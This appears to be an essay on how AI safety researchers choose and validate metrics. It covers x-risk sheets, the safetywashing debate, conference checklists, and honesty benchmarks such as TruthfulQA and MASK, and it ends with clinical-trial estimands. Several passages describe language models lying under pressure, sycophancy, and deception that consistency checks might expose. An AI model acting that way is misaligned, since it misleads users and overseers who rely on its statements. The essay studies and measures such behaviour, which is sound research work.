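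No item requires authors to explain why their metric tracks the hazard they named in item 2, or what result would count as progress. The notes on items 1 and 9 come closest to a progress criterion by suggesting that authors consider saying what would change their minds. A paper also cannot fail the sheet, which opens with a notice that no single answer decides whether a paper is relevant to existential risk.

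Item 3 is especially easy to satisfy. The notes list more than 30 contributing factors, including fail-safes, documentation, social pressure and job rotation, and nearly any paper fits at least one of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika have a good reason for making the item broad. Accidents in complex systems seldom have a single root cause, and requiring a direct link to some failure would exclude useful work, such as making a safety feature cheaper.

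### Forecasting world events and checking for consistency

One early questionnaire is in a 2022 paper from Hendrycks's group that introduced a benchmark for how well models forecast world events. Another is in a later paper by other researchers, who test models when nobody knows the right answers by looking for answers that contradict each other. For instance, a model's probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%.

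| | Forecasting | Consistency checks |
|---|---|---|
| How the work reduces risk | Better forecasts help political leaders decide | Contradictions may reveal that a model is deceiving people |
| Direct effects | Counters manipulative AI and the erosion of people's ability to reason well | "Not applicable" |
| What is at stake | Leaders avoid moments that could start a large conflict | Tests catch lies or errors by AI that could control critical infrastructure |
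| Dependence on people (item 7) | Not ticked | Ticked, because people wrote most of the tests |
| Why safety gains more | Unclear, but forecasting seems to be a specific skill | The authors left out all ideas about capabilities |
| Possible harm | Better prediction may make AI more powerful | Efforts to pass the tests may improve capabilities |
| Main caveats | Unsuited to very rare events, and may encourage risky behavior | Passing does not show that a model is safe |

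The forecasting sheet contains one real commitment, which is to suggest that safety researchers stop working on the problem if capabilities turn out to improve even when researchers only try to engineer better forecasting systems. Few statements in this field include such a condition. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already called this research area tentative because of this possible side effect. But the sheet doesn't specify how anyone would measure the side effect, how large it would have to be, or who would decide to stop.

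The more serious admission, in item 15, is that forecasting works best for events with a probability between about 5% and 95%, and that current forecasting metrics do too little to penalize people who ignore rare disasters. Yet the paper's theory of impact is about preventing catastrophes, which are rare.

Suppose a tournament has 1,000 questions and ranks forecasters by average squared error, where lower is better. One question concerns a catastrophe that then happens. Forecaster A gave it a 0% chance and forecaster B gave it 10%. On the other 999 questions, A has an average error of 0.198 and B has 0.200. A wins the tournament by 0.199 to 0.201, although only B gave any warning of the catastrophe.

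The authors therefore knew that the metric and the target could diverge, and they explained why in an appendix to a finished benchmark. Later in 2022, the ML Safety Newsletter announced a competition based on that benchmark, with $625,000 in prizes. The short notice describes forecasting as valuable and difficult for current models, but it doesn't mention the problem with rare events or the condition for stopping.

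The consistency sheet makes fewer commitments about the future and more about how people may use the results. A failed check means something is wrong, but the sheet says nobody should ever treat a pass as a guarantee of safety. This rules out a conclusion that a company might well want to draw, so it constrains what people can claim, but not the metric. The sheet also claims no direct effect, though it would have been easy to invent one.

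The answer to item 9 is "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." A reader can check this, and the sheet may have prompted the removal. But the answer doesn't show whether safety or capability will raise the score, and the paper's chess results suggest that capability matters a great deal. One test compares a chess program's evaluations of a position before and after the move it recommends, which should be about the same. When the program examined a single position before answering, its evaluation shifted by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 32.9% of cases. When it examined 3,200 positions, this happened in 0.5%.

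A developer could raise the consistency score just by making the program play better, which is the kind of progress item 14 is meant to flag. That box is empty in the paper's questionnaire. This is defensible for a paper that only proposes tests, but a team that adopted consistency as its metric would have the same problem as the developer who measures report accuracy.

The problem is smaller for some of the checks. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, large contradictions between an event and its opposite fell from 52.6% of cases to 10.9%. Large violations of Bayes' rule, which governs how conditional probabilities fit together, fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. In a version of the test with more randomness, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5. Bayes' rule is therefore the better choice for measuring something that general progress doesn't fix by itself. The sheet doesn't require authors to make this comparison.

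### How far the sheet spread

Hendrycks's group continued to use the sheet in three papers he worked on. *Representation Engineering* (2023), on finding and controlling concepts such as honesty inside a model, has one in an appendix. So do *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks meant to make chatbots behave harmfully, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which tests models for knowledge that could help people make biological or cyber weapons. Outside his group, the sheet appears in the consistency paper and in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023). These examples date from 2022 to March 2024, and it is unclear whether anyone still fills in the sheet.

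The answers vary a lot in quality. *HarmBench* describes a plausible way the work could do harm. Tools that automatically search for a model's failures could make AI more reliable, which would give companies more reason to let it act on its own. The paper concludes that the benefits currently outweigh this risk, and its reasoning is specific enough that a reader who disagrees can tell which claim to dispute.

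In its answer on direct effects, *The WMDP Benchmark* states that it "increases the barrier of entry for malicious actors to cause catastrophic harm." A benchmark can do that only if developers use it, the dangerous knowledge is removed from the model rather than merely hidden, and attackers have no other source. The sheet would have been much more informative if it had listed these conditions, because each of them can fail.

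The final answer in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* is even less informative. It is that the framework will hopefully enlighten people who want to solve the alignment problem, and that misuse is not a danger because malicious people already know its contents. One could write this about almost any framework, and no later finding could contradict it.

A workshop on machine-learning safety at the 2022 NeurIPS conference offered $50,000 for papers that gave good explanations of how they related to catastrophic or existential risk, the same amount it offered for the best papers. The explanations had to engage with existing arguments, which is a higher standard than filling in a box. But a researcher could still write one after the experiments were done.

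### The argument about box-ticking

The sheet drew criticism almost at once. On July 1, 2022, *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed its title, modeled on "greenwashing", as a name for misleadingly presenting a project as more helpful for alignment than it is. One example was a company that planned to train AI to use every software interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence.

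Hendrycks commented that this was why his group had introduced x-risk sheets. Researchers who claim to reduce existential risk would have to explain their thinking and collect evidence that they are not just advancing capabilities. As an example, he linked to the forecasting paper his group had posted the day before.

The sheets reminded a user called Bird Concept of the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before running a study. Most students had done what they wanted anyway, then hurriedly adjusted their answers before the deadline so that the faculty would let them proceed. Bird Concept cited the forecasting sheet as an example, arguing that at this level of abstraction researchers can find some way to claim that most AI papers reduce existential risk, whether or not they really do. Bird Concept was speaking from experience, having spent about two years building a platform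 where leading forecasters worked on questions about AI, then stopped after concluding that the work didn't really matter for alignment. Bird Concept expected widespread use of the sheets to increase safetywashing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something.

A user called TW123, who worked for Hendrycks but had not shown him the comment, replied. TW123 agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but thought they could exploit blog posts, social influence and vagueness much more easily. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their work was relevant to safety, and Bird Concept would have had no text to find unconvincing. A written claim also stays the same for every audience. With a fixed set of questions, people who mainly advance capabilities must either admit it or construct a contorted argument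 that others can refute.

Bird Concept is right about item 1. A paper on a better search engine could reuse the quoted answer, that the work could help settle facts that influence political leaders, almost word for word. The later items would be harder for such a paper, which would have to tick items 11 and 12 and would struggle with item 9. That part of the forecasting sheet also contains its most specific commitment, the condition for stopping, which Bird Concept did not discuss. TW123 complained, fairly, that the criticism had not explained what was unconvincing about the answer.

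But a claim being open to criticism makes a difference only if someone criticizes it and the authors have something to lose. TW123 hoped that reviewers and funders would challenge the answers directly, and conceded that the sheet would not help if they only looked at the boxes. TW123 was also a bit worried about every conference requiring the form, and preferred to limit it to papers presented as AI safety work or used to seek funding for it.

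Another commenter was less worried about deception than about sincere people fooling themselves. This person had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament with only a weak idea of how the work would make AI safer. Many colleagues, the commenter found, justified their own work by indirect benefits such as building the field. The commenter wanted people to be very skeptical of work whose direct effects are not promising. TW123 replied that indirect effects are often very large.

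The sheet can't settle that disagreement, but it has separate boxes for direct and indirect effects. Readers of the consistency sheet can see immediately that its whole case depends on indirect effects, which they could easily miss in an ordinary introduction.

### When the form is compulsory

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper submitted in 2020 to include a statement about its broader impact on society. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of those who had submitted a paper spent less than two hours on the statement, and over 75% of respondents thought the conference did not take it into account. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021.

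The survey had only 50 respondents. Even if they were a random sample, the 75% would be uncertain by about 12 points either way, and people who answer a survey about impact statements may not be typical. Two hours may be enough for a paper whose effects are obvious. The second result shows what researchers believed about the conference, which may not match what reviewers did. The belief still matters, because authors who expect nobody to use their answers have little reason to change a project in response to the questions.

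The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body for research on language processing, based its Responsible NLP Checklist partly on the NeurIPS checklist. One of its conferences, EMNLP 2025, published the completed checklists of all accepted papers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, August 2026) analyzes 73,922 responses from 3,214 of these papers, 1,809 in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a less selective track.

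Each checklist has five general questions and 18 follow-ups, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". For instance, authors who used human annotators must say whether they reported how they recruited and paid them. Authors should cite the relevant section of the paper for a "yes" and give an explanation for a "no". None of the questions is about why the authors chose their metric, so the study is evidence of how seriously researchers take forms in general.

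Some authors contradict themselves on the checklist by answering "no" to a general question, such as whether they used or created any data, code or models, and then "yes" to a follow-up about documenting them. The rate is 6% of checklists in the study's abstract, but in its results section it is 15.5% in the main track (281 of 1,809) and 18.1% in Findings. Jinnath and Zhao blame carelessness, which is probably part of the cause, but 171 of the 281 papers had contradictory answers to the question about "scientific artifacts", a term that authors could easily misunderstand. Disabling the follow-ups after a "no", as Jinnath and Zhao recommend, would prevent all these contradictions without making authors think harder about their answers.

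The most striking figure is the 53% of authors said to have dismissed the potential risks of their work. The questionnaire asked whether the paper discusses any such risks. Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "no" answers, which would be only 12% of the main track, so the 53% probably includes a much larger number of authors who answered "not applicable". Some of them may have been avoiding the question, while others had written papers with no risks worth discussing. Even a "no" only means that the paper doesn't discuss risks, not that its author believes there are none.

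Some authors also answered "yes" but pointed to a limitations section that discussed only technical details. The 53% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of authors who ignored risks.

Jinnath and Zhao also classed 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" in the main track as poor, meaning that they were empty or had at most about ten words. They acknowledge that a short explanation can be perfectly adequate. One sample explanation in their appendix, "The artifacts are used with their original license," has eight words and would count as poor. The 213 empty explanations are better evidence of neglect than the 721 short ones.

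Authors answered "yes" much more often to questions about experimental details than to those about ethics or human participants. Many papers involve no participants, which explains some of the gap. But authors also have to record their settings to run an experiment, so they can look up the answers to questions about experimental details. To say something new about risks, they have to think more at a time when they want to be finished.

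Authors also have an incentive to answer "yes". According to Jinnath and Zhao, an earlier study by Magnusson and others of 10,405 submissions found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Good papers probably do more of what the checklist recommends, so the answers need not have influenced the reviewers. But authors who notice the pattern have a reason to say "yes" whenever they can, and some authors in the earlier study gave the same answer to every question. The EMNLP data cover only accepted papers, so they cannot show whether papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted there too.

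### Too late for the metric

Authors fill in all these forms after they have chosen their metric, run the experiments and written the results. If they discover while filling in item 9 that their score mostly measures general ability, they can either repeat three months of work or spend an hour writing a better answer. The form can therefore hardly affect the design, but it can still improve what they claim. They can add a caveat, as the consistency researchers did, or admit that they don't know how the work relates to capabilities, as the forecasting researchers did.

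Authors usually know in advance which form they will have to fill in, so the form can influence their research before they submit. The ACL checklist, for example, includes a question about whether the authors report error bars or other statistics. A researcher who remembers this at the start may run each experiment five times instead of once, because they can't produce error bars on deadline day without those runs. But authors can write a convincing theory of impact in an afternoon for almost any set of results, so knowing they will need one puts no pressure on them at the start. An x-risk sheet would have more influence if it required both of the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, since a team would have to plan for those.

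The sheet may also help other people who have yet to choose a metric. Four of the papers discussed above introduce benchmarks or tests that others may use later. A team that wants to reduce the risk of war and reads the forecasting sheet to the end will learn that the benchmark provides little information about rare disasters, in time to rule it out as a metric. This only works if people read a paper's appendices before adopting its benchmark.

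### Forms that come before the work

Funders and training programs can ask the same questions before a project starts. DARPA asks Heilmeier's questions about proposed research programs, and UK AISI's fund requires applicants to address one of its two challenges. MATS, the training program where Casademunt and Juang did their work on fine-tuning, has had participants write research plans, which it graded. In each case, researchers can still change the metric if someone objects to it, and the objector has some power over what happens next.

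Asking early doesn't guarantee an honest or useful answer. Applicants who need the money have even more reason than authors to write what the reader wants to hear, as some of the aid workers in Valters's study did. A broad requirement also leaves the choice of metric mostly open. An applicant to UK AISI's fund could choose the challenge of designing systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and then measure either disclosure or report accuracy.

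A good grade or a grant doesn't show that a plan affected the metric. The simplest check would be to compare each plan with the finished paper to see whether the metric changed after a reviewer's comment, whether it still fits the target, and whether the authors explained any switch. This would show how often plans and papers differ, but not whether writing the plan helped, because more careful researchers may both write better plans and choose better metrics.

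To test whether stating the target question early improves the choice of metric, a program could randomly assign half of its trainees to write down their target question and progress criterion before choosing a metric, and the other half to do so only when they submit their papers. Reviewers who didn't know which half a paper came from would judge whether its metric answered its question. With 80 trainees, only a large effect would be detectable. If 16 of the 40 late writers and 8 of the 40 early ones chose a poor metric, the difference would still be on the borderline of what chance could produce.

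## What safety benchmarks say they measure and what they score

Researchers who publish a benchmark choose a metric for everyone who later uses it. A company that reports a good score for "honesty" may never have looked into why the researchers chose those questions. It relies on them to have stated correctly what the score means.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by following a chain from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. The claim is whatever people then conclude about a model's reasoning.

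Errors can arise in the task, the metric, or the claim based on the score. If a model's training data included the problems, the model can solve the task from memory. An exact-match metric can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Someone may conclude from a high score on arithmetic problems that a model is good at logic in general. In the terms used so far, the phenomenon is what the target question is about, and the task and metric together operationalize it.

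Under the two standard statistical checks, a benchmark's scores should agree with those from other tests of the same phenomenon (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with those from tests of something else (discriminant validity). An honesty test that ranks models exactly as a general-knowledge quiz does would fail the second check, even if its questions look sensible.

### Two reviews of published benchmarks

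Bean and 28 other expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon they measured. The reviewers considered 47.8% of these definitions contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness", a common target of alignment benchmarks, is one such term. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

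These figures are less reliable than they appear because the reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement across all 30 questions was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.524 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa was lowest, at 0.073, on whether a paper defined its phenomenon. The reviewers gave the same answer to that question for about 54% of the papers, while two people who each said "yes" to 78% of papers at random would agree on about 66%. Agreement was also low on whether a definition was contested (0.317) and whether a paper offered evidence of validity (0.305).

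The 78.2% is therefore a weak guide to how many benchmarks have a clear target. If two experts who read the same paper can't agree on whether it contains a definition, a developer who skims it to choose a metric is unlikely to learn precisely what the score means.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks for safety, broadly defined to include bias and privacy. It reports that 79% of them reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, 38% ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 34% state which risks they leave out.

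The review's coding table has a middle category for partial cases. The 79% evidently includes benchmarks that only partly rely on pass or fail, while the 34% excludes those that only partly describe their gaps, so both figures count partial cases against the field. The reviewers stopped adding benchmarks once new ones revealed no new patterns. This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of problems exist but a poor way to estimate how common they are, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

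A pass rate is a good metric for some target questions and a bad one for others. On AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests involving sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. A team that wants to know how reliably the model refuses will see little difference. But in a large collection of real conversations, 5.93% of requests involved sexual content and only 0.79% involved violence or extremism. If the model refused real requests at the same rates, it would fail to refuse about 115 sexual requests and 12 violent ones in every 10,000 conversations. A team that wants to know what users are exposed to would see a tenfold difference. (The main text of the review swaps the two categories. These figures follow its appendix.)

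The two reviews show that many authors don't clearly explain what their scores cover. The reviewers read only finished papers, so they can't show whether stating a target led anyone to design a better benchmark. Some authors may have written their definition after designing the benchmark, and others may have had a precise definition in mind but left it out of the paper. Neither review tested whether benchmarks with a stated definition were more valid than those without one.

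A careful statement of what counts as harm can still leave open what a benchmark should score. The categories in AIR 2024 come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, which is an unusually thorough way to define harm. The benchmark scores the refusal rate, but the same categories could have been used to measure exposure, severity or behavior over a long conversation instead.

### TruthfulQA and the falsehoods that people repeat

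Honesty is a clearer example of the mismatch between what a benchmark is meant to measure and what it scores. For years, researchers commonly measured honesty with *TruthfulQA*, which was designed to measure something else.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to measure how often language models repeat popular falsehoods. A model trained to predict text from the internet may say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because people often write that. Lin and colleagues called such answers *imitative falsehoods* and wrote 817 questions to provoke them, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories.

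According to the theory behind the benchmark, a larger model should make fewer mistakes in multiplication because it has learned more from its training text. But it should repeat popular misconceptions more often, because it has learned those better too. Lin and colleagues found this pattern of more frequent misconceptions. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human.

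TruthfulQA also checked that the larger models weren't just struggling with oddly worded questions. Changing one to three words in each of a set of questions turned them into ordinary trivia, and on these the larger models did better than the smaller ones. More knowledge did not produce a higher score on the benchmark itself, so it had good discriminant validity, at least for the models of 2021.

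Lin and colleagues were just as clear about what they did not measure. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided stating anything false. A model could therefore get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "No comment" every time, so they also scored how informative the answers were. In a footnote, they explained that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer, given the state of interpretability research. Telling a lie from a mistake requires knowing this.

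Two models could both answer the question about knuckles by saying that cracking them causes arthritis, one because it believes this and the other despite knowing that it's harmless. Only the second model is lying, but TruthfulQA marks both answers as false. A third model that believes the myth but denies it, perhaps to please a user, is also lying, yet TruthfulQA gives it full marks.

Later models reversed the trend that Lin and colleagues had found, and by 2024 more capable models were getting higher scores. Larger models had learned that the misconceptions were false, and developers had trained chatbots to give correct answers. Knowledge helps especially in the multiple-choice version, where the model must pick the true answer from a list and usually gains nothing by declining. The score still measured whether models state falsehoods. Some developers interpreted it as a measure of whether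 models say what they believe, but it had never measured that.

### How MASK separates belief from statement

The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) addresses the question that TruthfulQA set aside. MASK counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says without pressure.

The pressure comes from tasks, such as writing a press statement, in which honesty conflicts with another aim. The test of the model's belief consists of three questions about the same fact, plus two related questions if the original is a yes-or-no question. Another language model then extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program compares the positions.

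| | TruthfulQA | MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Target question | Does the model repeat popular falsehoods? | Does the model contradict its own beliefs under pressure? |
| How the model is questioned | Once, on a subject people often get wrong | Once under pressure and several times without |
| What the answer is compared with | The truth | The model's answers without pressure |
| A sincere mistake | Failure | Not a lie |
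| A refusal to answer | Truthful | Not a lie |

The sharper question also ruled out many examples that would have been easy to write. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that present "new evidence" for a false claim, because the evidence might persuade the model and make its false answer sincere. They left out matters of opinion. They also avoided obviously fictional settings and made-up names such as "ABC Company", which could suggest to a model that it was being tested and that nobody would be deceived. They report that these principles emerged while they were building the dataset, so the initial definition did not determine the whole design.

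The researchers tested the result in two ways. People labeled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. The researchers also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. Neither figure is perfect, but if the benchmark measured only knowledge, we would not expect it to predict a model's own account of whether it had lied.

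MASK's honesty score is the share of cases in which the model does *not* lie. This is a problem because a model without consistent beliefs cannot lie by MASK's definition, so ignorance raises its score. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases, the lowest rate of any model, so its honesty score was 86.9%. But it was openly honest in just 13.9% of cases, and in the other 73% it had no consistent belief or gave no clear answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest in 47.6% of cases but scored lower, at 73.4%, because it lied in 26.6%.

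The ranking changes if we count only the cases in which a model had a belief and took a clear position. Llama lied in 49% of those cases (13.1 of every 27.0) and Claude in 36% (26.6 of every 74.2). Which ranking to use depends on whether a team wants to know how many lies users will encounter or how a model behaves when it knows the truth.

This also affects the finding that models trained with more compute had lower honesty scores. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases in which a model had no belief, the correlation was still negative but weaker. It disappeared on a stricter measure that put each model under the same pressure ten times. The data support the conclusion that more compute did not make models more honest, but they are much weaker evidence that it made models less honest.

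### Comparing safety scores with a general capability score

The year before MASK, many of the same researchers had measured how widespread the problem was. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper that shares its title with Scholl's 2022 post, tested whether safety benchmarks rank models much as ordinary capability benchmarks do. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
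2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's *capability score*.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means opposite rankings.

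For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers called anything below 40% low.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
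| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. These correlations were measured on models available by mid-2024 and are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still works. A high correlation suggests that a developer could raise the safety score just by training a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety.

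The study's clearest case involves two metrics for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure has a calibration error of zero, and so does a model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. But the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. A team whose stated goal was to find out whether models know when they are likely to be wrong should have rejected the Brier score for comparing models, although it works well for comparing two calibration methods on one model.

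BBQ, a test for social bias, also shows that clearly stating what a benchmark's questions are for does not control how others report the scores. It includes ambiguous questions, in which a biased model will assume something about a person, and control questions, in which the text supplies the answer. Scores on the controls had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, as one would expect of a reading test. BBQ clearly presented the controls as a contrast to the ambiguous questions, but according to Ren, Basart and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind reported the control scores as a safety metric.

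### When safety really does improve with capability

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still measure the right thing, because some safety properties improve as models become more capable. In the invented example from the beginning, the better coding agent gave users fewer false assurances, though it was no more candid. Report accuracy was therefore a good metric for whether users get false assurances but a bad one for whether the agent is candid, even though its correlation with programming skill is the same in both cases.

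Ren, Basart and colleagues partly accept this. They argue that if a benchmark captures a real safety property that improves with capability, safety researchers should work on something else, because larger models will probably solve the problem anyway. That is a reasonable argument about what to work on, and it holds even if the benchmark is valid. But elsewhere they write that a high correlation with capability means the benchmark probably measures capability instead of a distinct safety attribute, which a correlation alone cannot establish.

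A low or negative correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. WMDP is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, so its scores are as closely tied to capability as any in the study. Developers can't raise a WMDP score by making a model more capable, which is why the researchers consider the benchmark safe from this kind of misuse. But developers could raise the score by making the model ignorant of biology in general.

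The study also challenges the idea that stating a target carefully is enough. For most of the areas it covers, the paper lists plausible arguments that the area is distinct from capability and others that it isn't, then treats the correlations as settling the matter. The researchers conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide and that alignment theory is a counterproductive way to direct research. The first conclusion is plausible, since similar arguments apply to older adversarial tests and to jailbreaks, yet the two had very different correlations. But nobody wrote down predictions before the correlations were known, so the study didn't measure how often such arguments are wrong. The second conclusion goes far beyond what benchmark scores can support. The correlations matter only to someone who has already decided that the goal is to improve safety by more than ordinary progress would.

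With only 26 models, many of the correlations are also imprecise. The true value for TruthfulQA could plausibly lie between about 60% and 90%, which is high even at the lower end. The estimate for Discrim-Eval is 33.2%, but the range runs from slightly below zero to over 60%, so it can't be confidently placed on either side of the 40% line. The real uncertainty is larger than these ranges because models from the same family are not independent.

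Later work on newer models and benchmarks suggests that scores for model behavior are often only loosely related to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, shows that small samples can mislead: two benchmarks seemed to rank models in opposite order, but the pattern disappeared in a panel of 18 models. The median correlation across the audited benchmarks was 0.22, so the audit does not infer that they share a single underlying safety factor.

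*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar difference among 56 benchmarks. Those labeled with the same capability tended to rank models in a similar order, while those labeled with the same safety concept did not. The paper doesn't take this as evidence that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as fairness may have several parts that vary independently. But it does make a label a poor basis for choosing a benchmark, since two teams that both write "we will measure fairness" could pick different benchmarks and reach opposite conclusions about which model is better.

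### Whether a checklist would have caught the honesty problem

Both reviews end with a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with several items to tick. They ask authors to define the phenomenon they want to measure and what they exclude, control for other skills that affect the score, choose representative examples, and explain how the task and metric follow from the definition. The reviewers advise using the list while the design can still change and publishing it as an appendix with a reason for every item skipped.

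Yu and colleagues' list has 37 items and focuses more on risk. Under it, authors should state whose values determine what counts as harm, justify any severity scale, and acknowledge that passing does not guarantee safety. Yu and colleagues also label each item by the effort it takes. When they applied the list to AIR 2024, the benchmark fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15.

TruthfulQA would have done quite well on the first list. Lin and colleagues defined truthfulness, explained their standard of truth and used control questions. They also had outsiders check their answers, and warned that a good score would not guarantee truthfulness in long texts or long conversations.

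The most relevant item comes with advice on benchmarks that require knowledge but aren't meant to measure it. The advice is to test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores so that they don't penalize ignorance, which is close to what MASK does. Whether the advice applies depends on the target. A test of honesty would have to follow it, but TruthfulQA could reasonably have said that knowing the truth is part of being truthful, and skipped the advice. The list can reveal a mismatch between target and score only after someone has written "honesty" as the target.

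The second list doesn't ask whether a score simply follows capability, although the x-risk sheet had boxes for this in 2022. Ren, Basart and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark. For TruthfulQA, this would have wrongly reassured readers at first, because larger models did worse in 2021 and the correlation would have been negative. A positive correlation appeared only as models changed, which is why the researchers also recommend repeating the check regularly.

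The people who create benchmarks may not be the ones who most need a checklist. Bean and colleagues judged that all but 18 papers made claims consistent with the scope of their own definitions, and this was one of the questions on which the reviewers agreed most. The change from truthfulness to honesty came later, when developers reported other people's benchmarks under new names. A developer could avoid this mistake by quoting the benchmark's definition next to the claim. Readers would then easily see that the definition doesn't fit the word "honesty", because it allows full marks for "No comment" and none for a sincere mistake.

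## Clinical trials that must state their question and outcome in advance

Readers of an alignment paper can rarely tell when the researchers chose their target or whether they later changed it. Medicine has kept such records for more than 20 years. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) trace them to a 1997 US law, the first to require researchers to register trials, which led to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. By 2005, an international committee of medical editors had made registration a condition of publication in its journals. A registry entry is dated and lists the trial's outcomes, the measurements that will show whether the treatment works. Anyone can compare the entry with the published paper and count the differences, so trials offer much better evidence about advance statements than alignment research does.

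### One trial with two correct answers

Researchers still have choices to make after they register an outcome. In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients receive a new drug and 100 receive a placebo. Doctors may add a second drug, called rescue medication, for patients who are not improving enough. The registered outcome is recovery within 12 weeks.

| | Drug | Placebo | Drug's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
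| Recovered without rescue medication | 50 | 20 | 30 points |
| Recovered after rescue medication | 10 | 30 | −20 points |
| All recoveries | 60 | 50 | 10 points |

The drug's advantage is 10 points if all recoveries count, and 30 if needing rescue medication counts as failure. Both figures are correct. A health service that will offer rescue medication anyway needs the 10-point figure, which shows how many more patients will recover if doctors start with the new drug. A patient who dreads the side effects of the rescue medication may care more about the 30-point figure.

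A company that chose between these questions after seeing the data would have a strong reason to choose the second. With groups of this size, a useless drug would produce a gap of at least 10 points in either direction about 18% of the time, but almost never a gap of 30. Choosing the second question would turn an inconclusive trial into a clear success, and the registered outcome would fit either question.

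Someone might also ask how well the drug works when no rescue medication is available. The trial does not show this directly, because some patients who recovered after rescue medication might have recovered without it. If we assume only that rescue medication never prevents a recovery, then without it the drug group would have had 50 to 60 recoveries and the placebo group 20 to 50, so the drug's advantage could be anything from 0 to 40 points.

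### Estimands

A trial's *estimand* is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common rules for drug trials, made the term central to its guideline E9(R1), the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The guideline distinguishes the estimand from the *estimator* (the method of calculation) and the *estimate* (the resulting number).

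An estimand has five attributes. The least familiar is the handling of *intercurrent events*, which occur after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists at all. Taking rescue medication, stopping treatment and dying are all examples. (ICH lists the other four as attributes and works intercurrent events into them, while later reviews count their handling as the fifth.)

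| Attribute | If all recoveries count | If needing rescue counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults who meet the trial's entry criteria | The same |
| Treatments compared | Drug or placebo, plus rescue medication as needed | Drug or placebo |
| Outcome variable | Recovery within 12 weeks | Recovery within 12 weeks without rescue medication |
| Intercurrent events | Ignore whether the patient took rescue medication | Treat rescue medication as failure |
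| Summary measure | Difference in the percentage who recover | The same |

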